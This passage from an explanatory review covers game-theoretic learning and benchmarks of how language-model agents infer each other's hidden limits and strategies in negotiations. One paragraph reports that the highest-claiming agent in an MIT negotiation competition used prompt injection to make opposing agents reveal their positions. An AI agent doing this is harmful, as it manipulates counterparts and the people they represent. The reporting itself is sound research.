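An agent with a $120 limit could therefore save its owner $20 by holding more often. If it holds 60% of the time, as an agent with a $100 limit would, the likelihood ratio of every hold is 1, and the probability of a $100 limit stays at 0.5 however long the two sides haggle. Game theorists call this pooling. Partial imitation weakens the evidence without removing it. If the agent with the higher limit holds 45% of the time, two holds raise the probability of a $100 limit from 0.5 to 0.64.

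Pooling hurts a seller more if the seller doesn't expect it. That seller would still use the 30% rate, conclude after two holds that the limit is probably $100, and cut its price. After five holds it would be 97% sure, although the correct probability would still be 50%. A seller that does expect the imitation ignores the holds and, with these numbers, asks for $120 anyway, so concealing the limit doesn't by itself get the buyer a better deal.

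Some moves are stronger evidence than others because fewer configurations allow them. A buying agent that obeys a $100 limit cannot accept a price of $110, so an acceptance at that price rules out a $100 limit. A refusal is more ambiguous, because an agent with a $120 limit might also refuse $110 in the hope of a better offer.

### Accurate forecasts without the instruction

Economists have studied this kind of updating in repeated games, where the same players face the same choices repeatedly. A strategy in such a game is a rule that gives a player's move, or the probabilities of its moves, after every possible history. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, considered players who start with beliefs about one another's strategies and update them by Bayes' rule. If those beliefs don't rule out the way the others really play, each player's forecasts of future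 play become accurate in the long run. It is enough for a player to give the true strategies any positive probability, a condition economists call a grain of truth.

The seller can learn to predict the buyer's moves even if it gives the buyer's true strategy only a small positive prior probability, w. The seller's forecast is a weighted average over all the strategies it considers possible, so it gives the buyer's actual moves at least w times the probability that the true strategy gives them. The seller's total log loss is therefore at most ln(1/w) higher than that of someone who knows the true strategy, no matter how long the game lasts.

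With w at 1%, that total is 4.6. Forecasting a 30% chance of a hold when the true chance is 60% carries an average penalty of 0.19 per round, so the seller can expect at most 24 rounds with an error of that size. With w at 50%, the seller can expect fewer than four.

Kalai and Lehrer also showed that if each player chooses the strategy that maximises its expected payoff given its beliefs, play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only its own strategy.

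However, the seller can forecast a buyer's moves accurately without identifying its instruction. If the two kinds of buyer pool, so that both hold with 60% probability, the seller can forecast that probability correctly in every round and never learn the limit.

The guarantee also covers only the path that play takes. Suppose the seller has never named a final price. Two candidate instructions may both fit everything the agent has done so far but imply completely different responses to a final price, and no amount of ordinary haggling will show which is correct. The seller often cares most about this kind of untried move, but trying it could lose the sale.

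For a seller with a copy of the underlying model, the grain of truth requires that the seller's list of candidate configurations include the agent's real one, or at least one that behaves the same way. Possible dollar limits are easy to list, but it is much harder to list everything the agent might have in its memory or find with its tools.

### Why an open mind is not enough

The economist John Nachbar showed that a player can't always satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition by keeping an open mind about what the other could do. A 1996 draft of his main paper begins with the obstacle that no forecasting method can predict every possible opponent. For any method of forecasting whether the buyer will hold, there is a strategy that holds whenever the method puts the chance of a hold at 50% or less, and raises the offer whenever the method puts it higher. Against that strategy, the forecast is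 wrong by at least 50 percentage points in every round. A seller therefore always has to leave some strategies out.

The main result, from Nachbar's *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (1997), concerns which strategies a player can reasonably leave out. Nachbar gives each player a set of "conventional" strategies, such as all those that a finite computer program can carry out. Ideally, the players could learn to predict any conventional strategies, and each would have a conventional best reply. They would then choose conventional strategies and successfully predict one another.

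Nachbar proved that for many games no beliefs achieve both when the sets are "neutral", meaning that they don't depend on the payoffs and treat the players and their actions alike. A neutral set that contains a strategy also contains trivial variants of it, such as the same strategy with two actions swapped.

The game of matching pennies shows how the conflict arises. Two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins a dollar if the coins match, and the opponent wins it if they differ. Suppose the matcher follows a rule with no randomness. The opponent could win every round by following the same rule with heads and tails swapped. The matcher could break even on average by tossing a coin, so the rule can be its best choice only if the matcher is convinced that the opponent isn't using the swapped version. But a neutral set contains the swapped version, and a matcher convinced it won't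 occur can't learn to predict it.

The theorem applies to matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and some other games however patient the players are. For other games in which neither player has a dominant strategy, it applies only if the players care little about the future. Nachbar claims only that open-mindedness can't rule out a failure of prediction, not that failure is certain or even likely. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) generalises the result.

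Norman (2022) replied to this in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, pointing out that for play to approach a Nash equilibrium, players only need to be able to learn strategies that are optimal for the other player, not every strategy in the set. Many of the games covered by Nachbar's theorem allow this weaker kind of learning, including coordination games, where both sides gain by choosing compatible actions.

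Nachbar's players also choose their strategies as best replies to their beliefs, whereas a deployed agent is a particular model with a particular prompt. A seller with a copy of the model can put that combination on its list without covering strategies in general. The problem returns if the buyer's agent is also forecasting the seller and choosing its moves to exploit what the seller expects.

### Two forecasters trying to outguess each other

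Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, proved a stronger negative result that applies to players in that position whatever they believe at the start and however they learn from each other's moves.

In one example, two people play matching pennies every day. Depending on how the coins fall, one buys the other an ice cream cone, a milkshake, a Coke or a bag of chips. Each player's type is their taste in these treats, which is fixed before the first game and unknown to the other player.

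Suppose player B has alternated between tails and heads for ten days, and player A, who wants to match B, predicts tails and so is certain to play tails. If B forecasts equally well, B predicts this and plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong. Both players can forecast well only if at least one of them randomises.

But a perfectly rational player randomises only when both options are worth exactly the same to it. If B thinks there is a 12.7% chance that A will play heads, B's tastes must satisfy one exact equation for heads and tails to be worth the same. B could have made only a finite number of different forecasts by that day, whereas tastes can vary continuously. The probability of an exact tie is therefore zero, so at least one player must be forecasting badly.

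This argument applies to players who think only about the current day. Foster and Young's theorem extends it to players who plan ahead. It assumes that the players are perfectly rational, learn only from observed actions, and have payoffs that differ by small private amounts from those of a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Every equilibrium of that zero-sum game must also require the players to randomise over all their actions. Under these conditions, at least one player almost certainly never learns to predict the other, meaning that the average squared error of its predictions doesn't shrink to zero. Play also doesn't settle near a Nash equilibrium.

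Language-model agents break the assumption of perfect rationality in a way that helps the forecaster. Software samples their output, so they can randomise without being indifferent between their options. If an agent holds 60% of the time because of its model, prompt and temperature, the seller can learn that rate, and the agent won't necessarily change its behaviour. Haggling over headphones also isn't close to zero-sum, since both sides lose if they fail to agree on a price that would have suited them. The theorem is more relevant to agents in direct competition, such as two trading programs that try to anticipate each other.

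Foster and Young also note that their result limits the players but not necessarily an observer. Under one simple learning rule, each player assumes the other will choose heads as often as it has so far, and picks the best reply. In games like matching pennies, the long-run frequencies then approach the equilibrium frequencies, even though the players never learn to predict each other's next move. A marketplace operator might similarly be able to forecast how often agents hold across thousands of negotiations, while the agents keep guessing wrong.

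### Goals and mistakes

Even a seller that could predict the buyer's agent perfectly in every situation might not know what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, explain this by splitting an agent into two parts. A reward function R describes how good each action is for the agent in each situation. A planner p turns the reward function into a policy π, which gives the agent's action in every situation:

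p(R) = π

The observer sees only the agent's policy, π. Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and outputs π.

If the buyer's agent refuses $110, it may have a limit of $100 and be following it correctly. Or it may have a limit of $120 and be bad at recognising a reasonable offer. It could even be trying to pay as much as it can and always picking the worst action for that purpose.

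Preferring the simplest explanation of an agent's behaviour doesn't help to identify its goal. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward function together. Reversing both the agent's goal and its planner leaves its behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program's length, so simplicity can't distinguish between an agent that wants something and one that wants the opposite. Some absurd explanations are also about as short as any explanation can be, including the one in which the agent's only goal is to do whatever it does.

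Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that the explanation a sensible person would give is longer, because it has to describe the agent's particular biases in detail. Their proofs depend on the programming language the observer uses to measure length, so they restrict the proofs to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly.

They propose adding "normative assumptions", beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People often agree about what someone else wants or when someone has made a mistake, so they must already share such assumptions.

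A seller that knows the buyer's underlying model is better placed than the observer in this argument. The model does the planner's job of turning an instruction into behaviour, and the seller can run a copy to see how it handles a $120 limit. If the copy never refuses $110 with that limit, incompetence is a poor explanation for the refusal. Some ambiguity remains because different instructions can lead the same model to act the same way, as when buyers pool. The argument applies much more strongly to an agent that runs on an unknown model or one its owner has heavily fine-tuned.

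### Posterior sampling in repeated games

Kalai and Lehrer's convergence result assumes that players calculate a best reply to everything they believe, which language models don't reliably do. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) replaces this exact calculation with posterior sampling. At each point, the agent draws one hypothesis about its opponent's strategy, with probability equal to its posterior, and plays a best reply as if that hypothesis were certain.

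In the two-limit example, after two holds, a seller that used posterior sampling would act as if the limit were $100 with probability 0.8 and as if it were $120 with probability 0.2. It sometimes gambles on the less likely case, which costs something compared with weighing both. Kang proved that, with payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, the cost is at most

1 − Σ p²

where the sum runs over the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses. At 0.8 and 0.2, the bound is 0.32. At 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 0.02, so the cost of sampling almost disappears once the agent is nearly sure.

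Using this bound, Kang proved that if every agent uses posterior sampling and certain conditions hold, play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. Like Kalai and Lehrer's result, this concerns only the path that play takes. The agents only have to learn to tell apart strategies that would call for different replies, not identify each other's strategies exactly.

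The conditions are demanding. Each agent chooses among a finite list of possible opponent strategies, which must include the true one. The evidence must eventually rule out every other strategy on the list that would affect the agent's payoffs. Each agent must carry out the plan it selects. Following Norman, Kang also excludes a class of adversarial games that includes rock-paper-scissors.

The hardest condition to accept is that the opponent's list must include the agent's actual strategy. Kang points out that even an agent that keeps learning follows one fixed rule for choosing moves based on the history of play, so its opponent has a definite strategy to discover. But a short list of simple patterns wouldn't normally include a rule for sampling hypotheses and replying to them. This is close to the difficulty Nachbar identified, and Kang handles it by assuming that the list includes the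 rule.

Kang tested the idea with Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, playing against a copy of itself in five repeated games. In one game, Lemons, a seller chooses between high and low quality while a buyer decides whether to buy. If they play only once, the seller does better with low quality, so the buyer should not buy. When the game repeats, the buyer can keep the seller honest by refusing to buy for three rounds after a low-quality sale.

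Every game ran for at least 200 rounds, and Kang scored play from round 190 to round 200 and averaged the scores over 20 runs. The model either chose an action directly with its reasoning switched off, predicted the opponent's next move and then replied, or used posterior sampling. For posterior sampling, the model picked the opponent's strategy from a list of labels, and a program then simulated several replies and chose the best.

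| What Kang scored | Direct choice | Predict, then reply | Posterior sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium action, payoffs known | 100% in four games, 0% in Lemons | 100% | 100% |
| A named cooperative pattern, payoffs known | 0% | 0% | 99.5–100% |
| Any equilibrium action, payoffs learned from noisy results | 69–100% | 60–100% | 90.5–100% |
| A named cooperative pattern, payoffs learned from noisy results | 0–10% | 0–15% | 73–79% |

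The first row counts almost any stable outcome as a success. For example, permanent cooperation and permanent betrayal both score 100% in a prisoner's dilemma. The cooperative patterns are a harder test because they make sense only to a player that considers how its opponent will react in later rounds. Players that looked one move ahead almost never sustained these patterns, which fits Kang's theory.

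These results are weak evidence that the model can infer a hidden strategy. In the tests of cooperative patterns, the prompt described the pattern and told the agent to expect its opponent to follow it, and the opponent was a copy with the same information. Kang presents these tests as checks on whether an agent can carry out a cooperative plan once it already has favourable beliefs. The simulation program also found the best reply, so the model mainly chose a label that its prompt had already made the obvious answer. The headphone seller has no such hint about the buyer's limit and has far fewer than 190 rounds to learn it.

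## What agents learn about each other in negotiations and games

A seller could use Bayes' rule to work out the headphone buyer's limit from a series of offers and refusals, but a language model that bargains may not do this. To find out what the model learns, researchers need a counterpart whose hidden information they know. They can then compare the model's beliefs with the truth, and its profit with the highest profit it could have made.

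Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, built such a counterpart for TERMS-Bench, a benchmark of haggling over a single price. The counterpart is a program that follows fixed formulas, not a language model with a prompt. Its reservation price, level of urgency and stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive) are hidden. A language model, GPT-5.2, puts the program's decisions into words but can't change them. The agent being tested plays the buyer or the seller, knows its own reservation price, and has ten rounds to reach a deal.

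### How the program haggles

When the program plays the seller, each new price closes part of the distance to its reservation price r:

next price = last price − λ × (last price − r) + noise

If the agent hasn't just conceded anything, λ is 0.12 for a neutral seller in no hurry and 0.40 for one in the greatest possible hurry. A conciliatory stance raises λ and an aggressive one lowers it. A large concession by the agent also lowers λ, so an agent that gives a lot away gets less in return.

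Suppose the program asks for $90, then $84, then $79.20. The second cut is 80% of the first, so λ must be 0.2. The first cut, $6, is therefore 20% of the distance from $90 to r, which makes r $60. Noise and the program's reactions to the agent make this calculation less exact, and the agents don't normally receive the formula, but the prices still contain evidence about the limit.

The program never accepts an offer that violates its reservation price, and it walks away only if an offer violates that price in the later rounds. Accepting and walking away are both strong evidence about the reservation price, but they also end the negotiation, so an agent can only use what it learns from counter-offers and messages.

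In May 2026, Zhang and colleagues tested 13 models on the same 1,800 episodes, split evenly among six versions of the program. The versions differ in how strongly they react to the agent's recent offers and in whether the tone of their messages reflects their real stance. In a third of the episodes, no price suited both sides.

### Deals, profits and beliefs

Nearly all the models could close a deal, but they differed widely in how much of the surplus they got. The surplus is the gap between the most the buyer would pay and the least the seller would take. If those figures are $200 and $150, a price of $190 gives the seller 80% of the surplus. The table shows some of the results, with a missed deal counted as 0%.

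| Agent | Deals closed when possible | Share of surplus | Belief error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 69% | 0.222 |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 69% | 0.218 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.2% | 66% | 0.229 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 61% | 0.228 |
| Grok 4.20 | 99.1% | 60% | 0.212 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 52% | 0.247 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 19% | 0.251 |
| Fixed rule | 99.9% | 39% | none |

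The fixed rule does not use beliefs; with each offer, it moves 30% of the remaining distance towards its own reservation price. It still earned twice as much as GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model.

Agents reported their beliefs about the program's reservation price, urgency and stance during play, and belief error combines their mistakes on all three. Grok had the most accurate beliefs of the 13 models but came ninth in surplus. For every frontier model, belief error stayed flat or rose over the ten rounds, whereas it should fall if an agent is learning from the program's moves. Most of the error concerned the program's stance.

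Selection may partly explain why the error stays flat across rounds. Easy negotiations end early, so the averages for later rounds come mostly from difficult ones. Doubao, for example, needed only about two rounds on average when it opened as the seller. Agents could therefore be learning a little within each negotiation without the average error falling, but the flat error does rule out the steady improvement that Bayes' rule would normally produce.

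The program's messages didn't help either. In some versions their tone was a clue to its stance, and in others it was always neutral. Every model earned less when the tone was informative, by between 1 and 6 percentage points of the surplus. Zhang and colleagues also removed the messages for three models. In episodes with an ordinary overlap between the two limits, Claude Opus 4.6's share of the surplus then rose from 67% to 71%, and Grok's from 59% to 63%. The researchers attribute this to friendly messages leading agents to concede too much and pressure disrupting their play.

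This is compatible with Alavi and Nozari's finding that a buyer's messages reveal its budget. In their experiment, another model's only task was to infer the budget from the finished transcript. A seller's agent has to judge the buyer's messages while also responding to them. In TERMS-Bench, the tone of those messages also mainly concerned the buyer's stance, which matters less than its limit.

### What the hidden facts are worth

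To find out why agents fell short, Zhang and colleagues gave some of them extra information. In one condition, the agent received the correct posterior in every round, which gave the expected value and likely range of the program's reservation price and the probabilities for its urgency and stance. The researchers could calculate these because they knew the formulas. In another condition, the agent received the true values.

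They also computed a reference policy, which knows the formulas and chooses the action with the highest expected profit given the posterior. The gap between this policy and an unaided agent then splits into three parts:

reference − unaided = (with posterior − unaided) + (with true values − with posterior) + (reference − with true values)

Each term is an average profit. The researchers call the three parts inference, uncertainty and control. Inference is what the agent gains from being given correct beliefs, uncertainty is what it gains from then learning the truth, and control is the remaining gap.

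| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

The shares in each row add up to 100%, but a single share can be negative or above 100%. Suppose an unaided agent earns $10 on average and the reference policy earns $20, a gap of $10. If the agent earns $10.10 with the posterior and $23.10 with the true values, the first gain is 1% of the gap and the second is another 130%. The agent now earns $3.10 more than the reference policy, so control is −31%.

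An agent can beat the reference policy because that policy never observes the true values. It sets prices that do well on average across the buyer's possible limits, whereas an agent that knows the buyer's limit can ask for just under it. The reference policy also uses a coarse grid of prices and types, which may slightly reduce its earnings. GPT-4o-mini's −6% means it earned slightly less with the correct posterior than without it.

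Opus 4.7 had more left to infer than the 1% might suggest, since its belief error was 0.229. The reference policy also acts on the posterior, and it earned far more than Opus 4.7 did with the same probabilities. Opus 4.7 evidently couldn't turn a range of possible limits into good prices, perhaps because it didn't know how the program would respond to those prices. Once it knew the exact limit, it no longer had to work from a range.

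In a related test with GPT-5, the program's reservation price was the hidden fact that mattered most. With no extra information and no messages from the program, GPT-5 captured 56% of the surplus. Providing the formulas raised this to 61%, and adding the program's version, urgency and stance raised it to 64%. Adding the reservation price raised it to 97%. All the other information together had closed only 19% of the gap between the 56% and 97% results.

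In the headphone example, the formulas correspond most closely to the buyer's underlying model, and urgency and stance correspond to its tone. Knowing either helped GPT-5 a little, but knowing the $200 limit would be worth far more to the seller. A weak seller might not profit even from knowing the limit. GPT-4o-mini captured 20% of the surplus with no information and 18% with all of it, even though it reported the program's type almost perfectly when it had all the information.

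Better general advice also improved GPT-5's bargaining considerably, without any new information about the particular counterpart. Zhang and colleagues used an automatic method to rewrite the model's bargaining instructions over many practice episodes. The final version advised it to open ambitiously, concede in small and shrinking steps, and walk away from deals that couldn't work. On new episodes, its score rose from 0.674 to 0.776, which closed 38% of the gap to the optimum. The score counted correct walk-aways as well as surplus, so this gain isn't directly comparable with the gains from disclosure.

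The ranking of models hardly changed when the researchers based the prices on the histories of 831 Amazon products. But the program is a simpler opponent than a real buyer's agent, because its type is just two numbers and a label, and its formulas never change. A real agent has instructions in ordinary language, and nobody can calculate the exact posterior over every instruction its owner might have written. A seller's estimate from a copy of the buyer's model would be less reliable than the posterior Opus 4.7 received. Companies have also released stronger models since May 2026, which may handle uncertainty better.

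### From observation to belief

TERMS-Bench measured beliefs by having agents report them, but a model may contain better information than it reports. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looked for that information inside three open models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B.

The models played three kinds of game. In repeated games with two actions, the opponent chose between them with fixed hidden probabilities, like a buyer that holds its offer 60% of the time. In a three-player version of poker, the hidden fact was an opponent's card. In Chameleon, a word game, all players but one know a secret word. Each player gives a one-word clue, and those who know the word try to identify the player who doesn't.

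The researchers recorded the numbers in one of a model's middle layers just before it chose its action. They trained a linear probe, a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict the hidden fact. The probe was more accurate than the model's own answer in four of the five tests. The exception was the secret word in Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a cruder way of reading the model.

A probe might be doing the inference itself rather than reading it from the model, so Sobotka and colleagues trained a similar predictor on the raw game history. It came close to the probe at estimating how often the opponent chose each action, which takes little more than counting. On harder questions, such as which of two payoff tables the opponent was playing by, only the probe did better than guessing. For those questions, the model itself must have done some of the inference.

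The models' internal beliefs still had weaknesses. When the prompt listed two possible opponents and each one's odds of choosing each action, probes on the larger models identified the actual opponent more than 75% of the time. Accuracy fell below 65% when each opponent used different odds in red and blue rounds, and it was sometimes close to chance when a model had to work out each opponent's strategy from a payoff table.

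The models also learned less from later evidence. Under Bayes' rule, each of the opponent's actions should shift the log-odds between two types by its log-likelihood ratio. If the opponent's odds of taking each action are fixed, the same action should cause the same shift in round 15 as in round 1. Sobotka and colleagues compared these correct shifts with the shifts in each model's internal beliefs. By round 10 of the repeated games, the correlation between them had fallen to less than half its starting value. Llama's early shifts were about the right size, but its later ones were too small. In the example of the two limits, a seller's agent with this weakness would double the odds of a $100 limit the first time the buyer holds, but barely adjust them when the buyer holds again later.

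The researchers could also read the opponent's first and most recent actions from Llama's internal state more easily than those from the middle rounds. This pattern resembles one that psychologists find in people's memory, though it doesn't prove that Llama ignored the middle rounds when it chose its own actions.

The newer models, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote out their reasoning before answering. They stated more accurate beliefs than the older models in nearly all tests and did well in the red and blue rounds. Their updates also drifted from Bayes' rule, but more slowly.

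### From belief to action

The open models made poor use of the information they had. In the repeated games, Sobotka and colleagues used a probe to read the model's belief, then calculated what a player would earn by always choosing the best reply to it. This strategy beat the model's own play in about 95% of games. Llama gained only about a third of the possible improvement over random choice, though best replies to its internal belief would have gained almost all of it.

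One cause was Llama's bias towards the action labelled A, whatever the payoffs. Llama still favoured A when the researchers listed B first, so the order of the options wasn't the reason. Putting the probed belief into the prompt reduced this bias and changed the models' choices considerably, but didn't consistently improve their payoffs.

This gap is also smaller in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, choosing the best reply to its own stated belief would have raised the expected payoff in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games. A price negotiation offers many more than three possible moves, so the gap may well widen again there.

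Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, studied the same steps in a simpler game, a version of matching pennies in which a hider chooses one of two places and a seeker tries to choose the same one. The opponents were algorithms that learn from the other player's moves, and some also model how that player learns. Because the researchers knew these algorithms, they could look up exactly what an opponent predicted and the probability of each of its possible next moves.

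GPT-5.4 was bad at inferring what its opponent expected it to do. Over 24 recorded matches, it estimated the probability that the opponent assigned to GPT-5.4's next move, with an average squared error of 0.027. Answering 50% every time would have given an error of 0.013.

In a smaller test, Xie and colleagues replaced GPT-5.4's estimate of its opponent's expectation with the true one. The share of decisions in which GPT-5.4 chose the best action rose from 66.7% to 96.3%, a large difference, though the test covered only 54 decisions from six matches. GPT-5.4 did much worse when given expectations from other decisions, so it was using the content of the information and not just responding to its presence.

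This result differs from that of TERMS-Bench, where correct beliefs hardly helped Opus 4.7, but the two studies supplied different kinds of information. GPT-5.4 received a fact about its opponent's actual state, which is more like learning the program's true type than receiving a posterior. With two places to choose from, that fact also nearly determines the best move, because a hider whose opponent expects it on the left should go right. A seller given a probability distribution over a buyer's limits still has to work out what price to offer.

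When Xie and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the opponent's exact algorithm, it calculated the opponent's next-move probabilities to within 0.001 at 52 of 54 points.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to predict the probabilities of an opponent's next moves, but it still depended on being told the opponent's type and settings. Its average squared error was 0.012 with those details and 0.052 with only the history of play. Further training in which half the examples omitted the details reduced the history-only error by about a third compared with training that always included them. Forecasts improved for the more sophisticated opponents but got worse for the simplest one.

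A model can also learn to win without learning to forecast. Qwen2.5-7B initially lost to one of the more sophisticated opponents, with an average score of −13.5 over 50 rounds as seeker. After training on examples of good moves, it scored +2.3. A version trained to state the opponent's strategy as well as choose a move also played better, but it predicted the next move less accurately than if it had always predicted 50%. A good result in a negotiation is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood the other side.

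### One model with 253 sets of instructions

In TERMS-Bench, every model had the same instructions, but each developed a recognisable bargaining style. Claude Opus 4.6 tended to start high and give ground slowly. In one episode, it was selling with a minimum price of $49.60, and the buyer would pay up to $82.60. It asked for $88, came down in steps to $79 and sold at that price, gaining 89% of the surplus. The share of the surplus a model won on completed deals varied less than half as much across the six versions of the program as it did between models.

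Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, kept the model constant and let people write the instructions. In a competition run from MIT, 253 participants from more than 50 countries wrote prompts for GPT-4o-mini and could test them against others before submitting a final version. The agents then played one another in about 120,000 negotiations over a chair sale, a lease and a job offer. The organisers judged the agents on how much value they claimed, how much they created for both sides, how satisfied their counterparts were and how quickly they reached a deal.

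The prompts clearly affected the results. A language model scored each prompt for warmth, meaning how strongly it told the agent to be friendly and sympathetic. Agents with warmer prompts reached more deals and earned more in multi-issue negotiations. In completed deals, they claimed less than colder agents, while agents with more dominant prompts claimed more. Participants chose their own wording, so warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways that influenced these results.

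The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection to get its opponents to reveal their positions. Prompt injection means placing text in a message so that the other model treats it as an instruction. The tactic made the agent very unpopular, and it ranked in the bottom 4th percentile for counterpart satisfaction. Those counterparts were other AI agents, but in a separate part of the competition Vaccaro and colleagues found a moderate correlation of 0.54 between the ratings of agents and people. A seller that wants repeat customers would therefore have reason to care about such a score.

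The agent that won overall instead combined conventional negotiation planning with techniques specific to language models. GPT-4o-mini also looks more capable in the competition than in TERMS-Bench, where it gained nothing from knowing the other side's limit. This may be because a participant's prompt can tell the agent how to use such information. All the agents in the competition ran on GPT-4o-mini, so the success of prompt injection there doesn't show that it would work against a current model.

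## How well the model and its instructions together predict behaviour

Suppose the headphone seller has quoted $185 and wants to forecast whether the buyer's agent will accept. Three forecasters could read the same conversation and still disagree, because they know different things about the agent. With made-up figures, their forecasts might look like this:

| Forecaster | What it knows about this buyer | Chance of accepting $185 |
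|---|---|---|
| Model only | The underlying model | 50% |
| Model and instructions | Also that the limit is $200 | 80% |
| Fully informed | Also the rest of the configuration and the private history, including a rival shop's price of $170 | 5% |

The model-only forecast is an average over all the instructions that owners give to agents on this model:

P(action | model) = Σ P(instructions) × P(action | model, instructions)

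The forecast with the instructions is a similar average over everything the agent might have seen in private. To measure what the instructions add, a researcher would compare the two forecasts of each action the agent really took:

gain = average of [log P(action | model, instructions) − log P(action | model)]

Each term is a log-likelihood ratio. If the forecasters use their information correctly, the average over many agents can't be negative, but extra information can make a single forecast worse. If the agent refuses $185 because of the rival shop, the forecaster who knew the limit and gave an 80% chance of acceptance did worse than the one who gave 50%. Even the fully informed forecaster can't be certain, because the agent's output is partly random.

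No published study seems to have scored all three forecasters on the same agents. The closest is *Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026), which tested a predictor on 91 bargaining agents from a university competition. Every team had to use Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite, so the agents differed mainly in their prompts and control code. The researchers trained the predictor on games between 13 other models that all had the same prompts, then gave it a few past games by each competition agent. It had to forecast whether the agent would accept an offer and what the agent would propose next.

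Shapira and colleagues' predictor never saw an agent's prompt, but it did better than a large language model that read the past games and made its own forecast. Part of its success came from using the internal state, rather than the answer, of a small language model that read the dialogue. With 16 past games per agent, this raised the AUC for accept-or-reject forecasts by about 4 points and cut the error in forecasts of bargaining offers by 14%. They didn't test the same predictor with the prompts, which would show how much the instructions add to past behaviour.

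### Habits that come with the model

Some models behave so consistently that their name alone is enough to predict them well. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, had ten open models play one another in five classic games. In Chicken, each player either dares or gives way, and both do worst if both dare. The 8-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite 4.1 dared in 96% of rounds, while the 3-billion and 30-billion versions never did. Someone who knew that an agent ran on Granite, without knowing the version, could have been completely wrong about how it would play.

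Model families were more consistent in a game where two firms each decide how much to produce. Qwen and Llama models competed aggressively, while most Granite and Mistral models held back. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) also found that four models used different mixes of strategies. Mistral Large had the most even mix. Tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, made up about 30% of it.

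These habits don't always carry over from one game to another. *GENSTRAT* (2026) measured how well 12 models played 50 games. The variance from models being relatively better at some games than others was about a third as large as the variance from their overall strength. Without Llama 3.3 70B, the ratio rose to about two-thirds, though with a wide margin of error. These results concern skill rather than choice of moves, but they are a reason for caution when using a model's record in one kind of game to predict how it will play another.

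Small differences between models also take many runs to detect, though a gap as wide as 96% versus zero would show up almost immediately. Mammadli and colleagues estimated that researchers need about 150 runs of each pairing before additional runs stop revealing new differences.

In Anthropic's Project Deal, the same broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $38 when Haiku represented the seller and $65 when Opus did. The buyer had told his agent to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout. Knowing these instructions would have helped a forecaster predict the wording of the agent's messages, but the seller's model made a large difference to the price.

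Unlike Project Deal, *Agentic Interactions* found large effects from who wrote the prompt. The writers' gender and personality helped to explain the outcomes, although the agents had no access to either, so the prompts must have reflected something about their writers that affected the bargaining.

Part of the disagreement may come from how much the prompts differed. *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind* (2025) tested 625 combinations of prompts, all assigning the same roles, in a word-guessing game. The choice of combination hardly affected how long two Llama models lasted in the game, and model size was a much better predictor. In the MIT competition run by Vaccaro and colleagues, by contrast, people gave one model substantially different strategies and got very different results. If this explanation is right, a forecaster gains more from learning that a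 buyer has a strict deadline than from learning how the consumer worded it.

### One game told as 6,000 stories

*Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) measured how much context changes a model's choices when the underlying game stays the same. It used a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does.

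Llama 3.3 70B turned this game into stories, 100 for each of 60 combinations of topic, setting and relationship. The ten topics included sport, business and fifth-century politics. The setting was the real world or an imaginary one, and the two characters were allies, enemies or neutral acquaintances. The stories described the consequences of each choice without giving the points. In one story, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank each choose between strict and flexible loan conditions.

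GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B then played one of the characters and chose option A or B. Robinson and Burden showed them every story twice, with the labels swapped the second time.

The story's topic affected cooperation much more than the model did. Averaged over all the stories, GPT-4o cooperated 59% of the time, Claude 55% and Llama about 48%, a range of about 12 points. Llama's rate alone varied from 26% in stories about sport to 75% in those about twenty-first-century global politics. The relationship between the characters also had an effect, with GPT-4o cooperating with 72% of allies, 61% of neutral acquaintances and 44% of enemies.

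Some effects appeared only when features were combined. In stories about allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o's rate fell from 98% in the real world to 37% in an imaginary one, although its overall average was 59% in both settings. A forecaster who learned the effect of each feature separately would have missed this drop. The models were also just as inconsistent in their choices when they mentioned in their reasoning that the story was a prisoner's dilemma.

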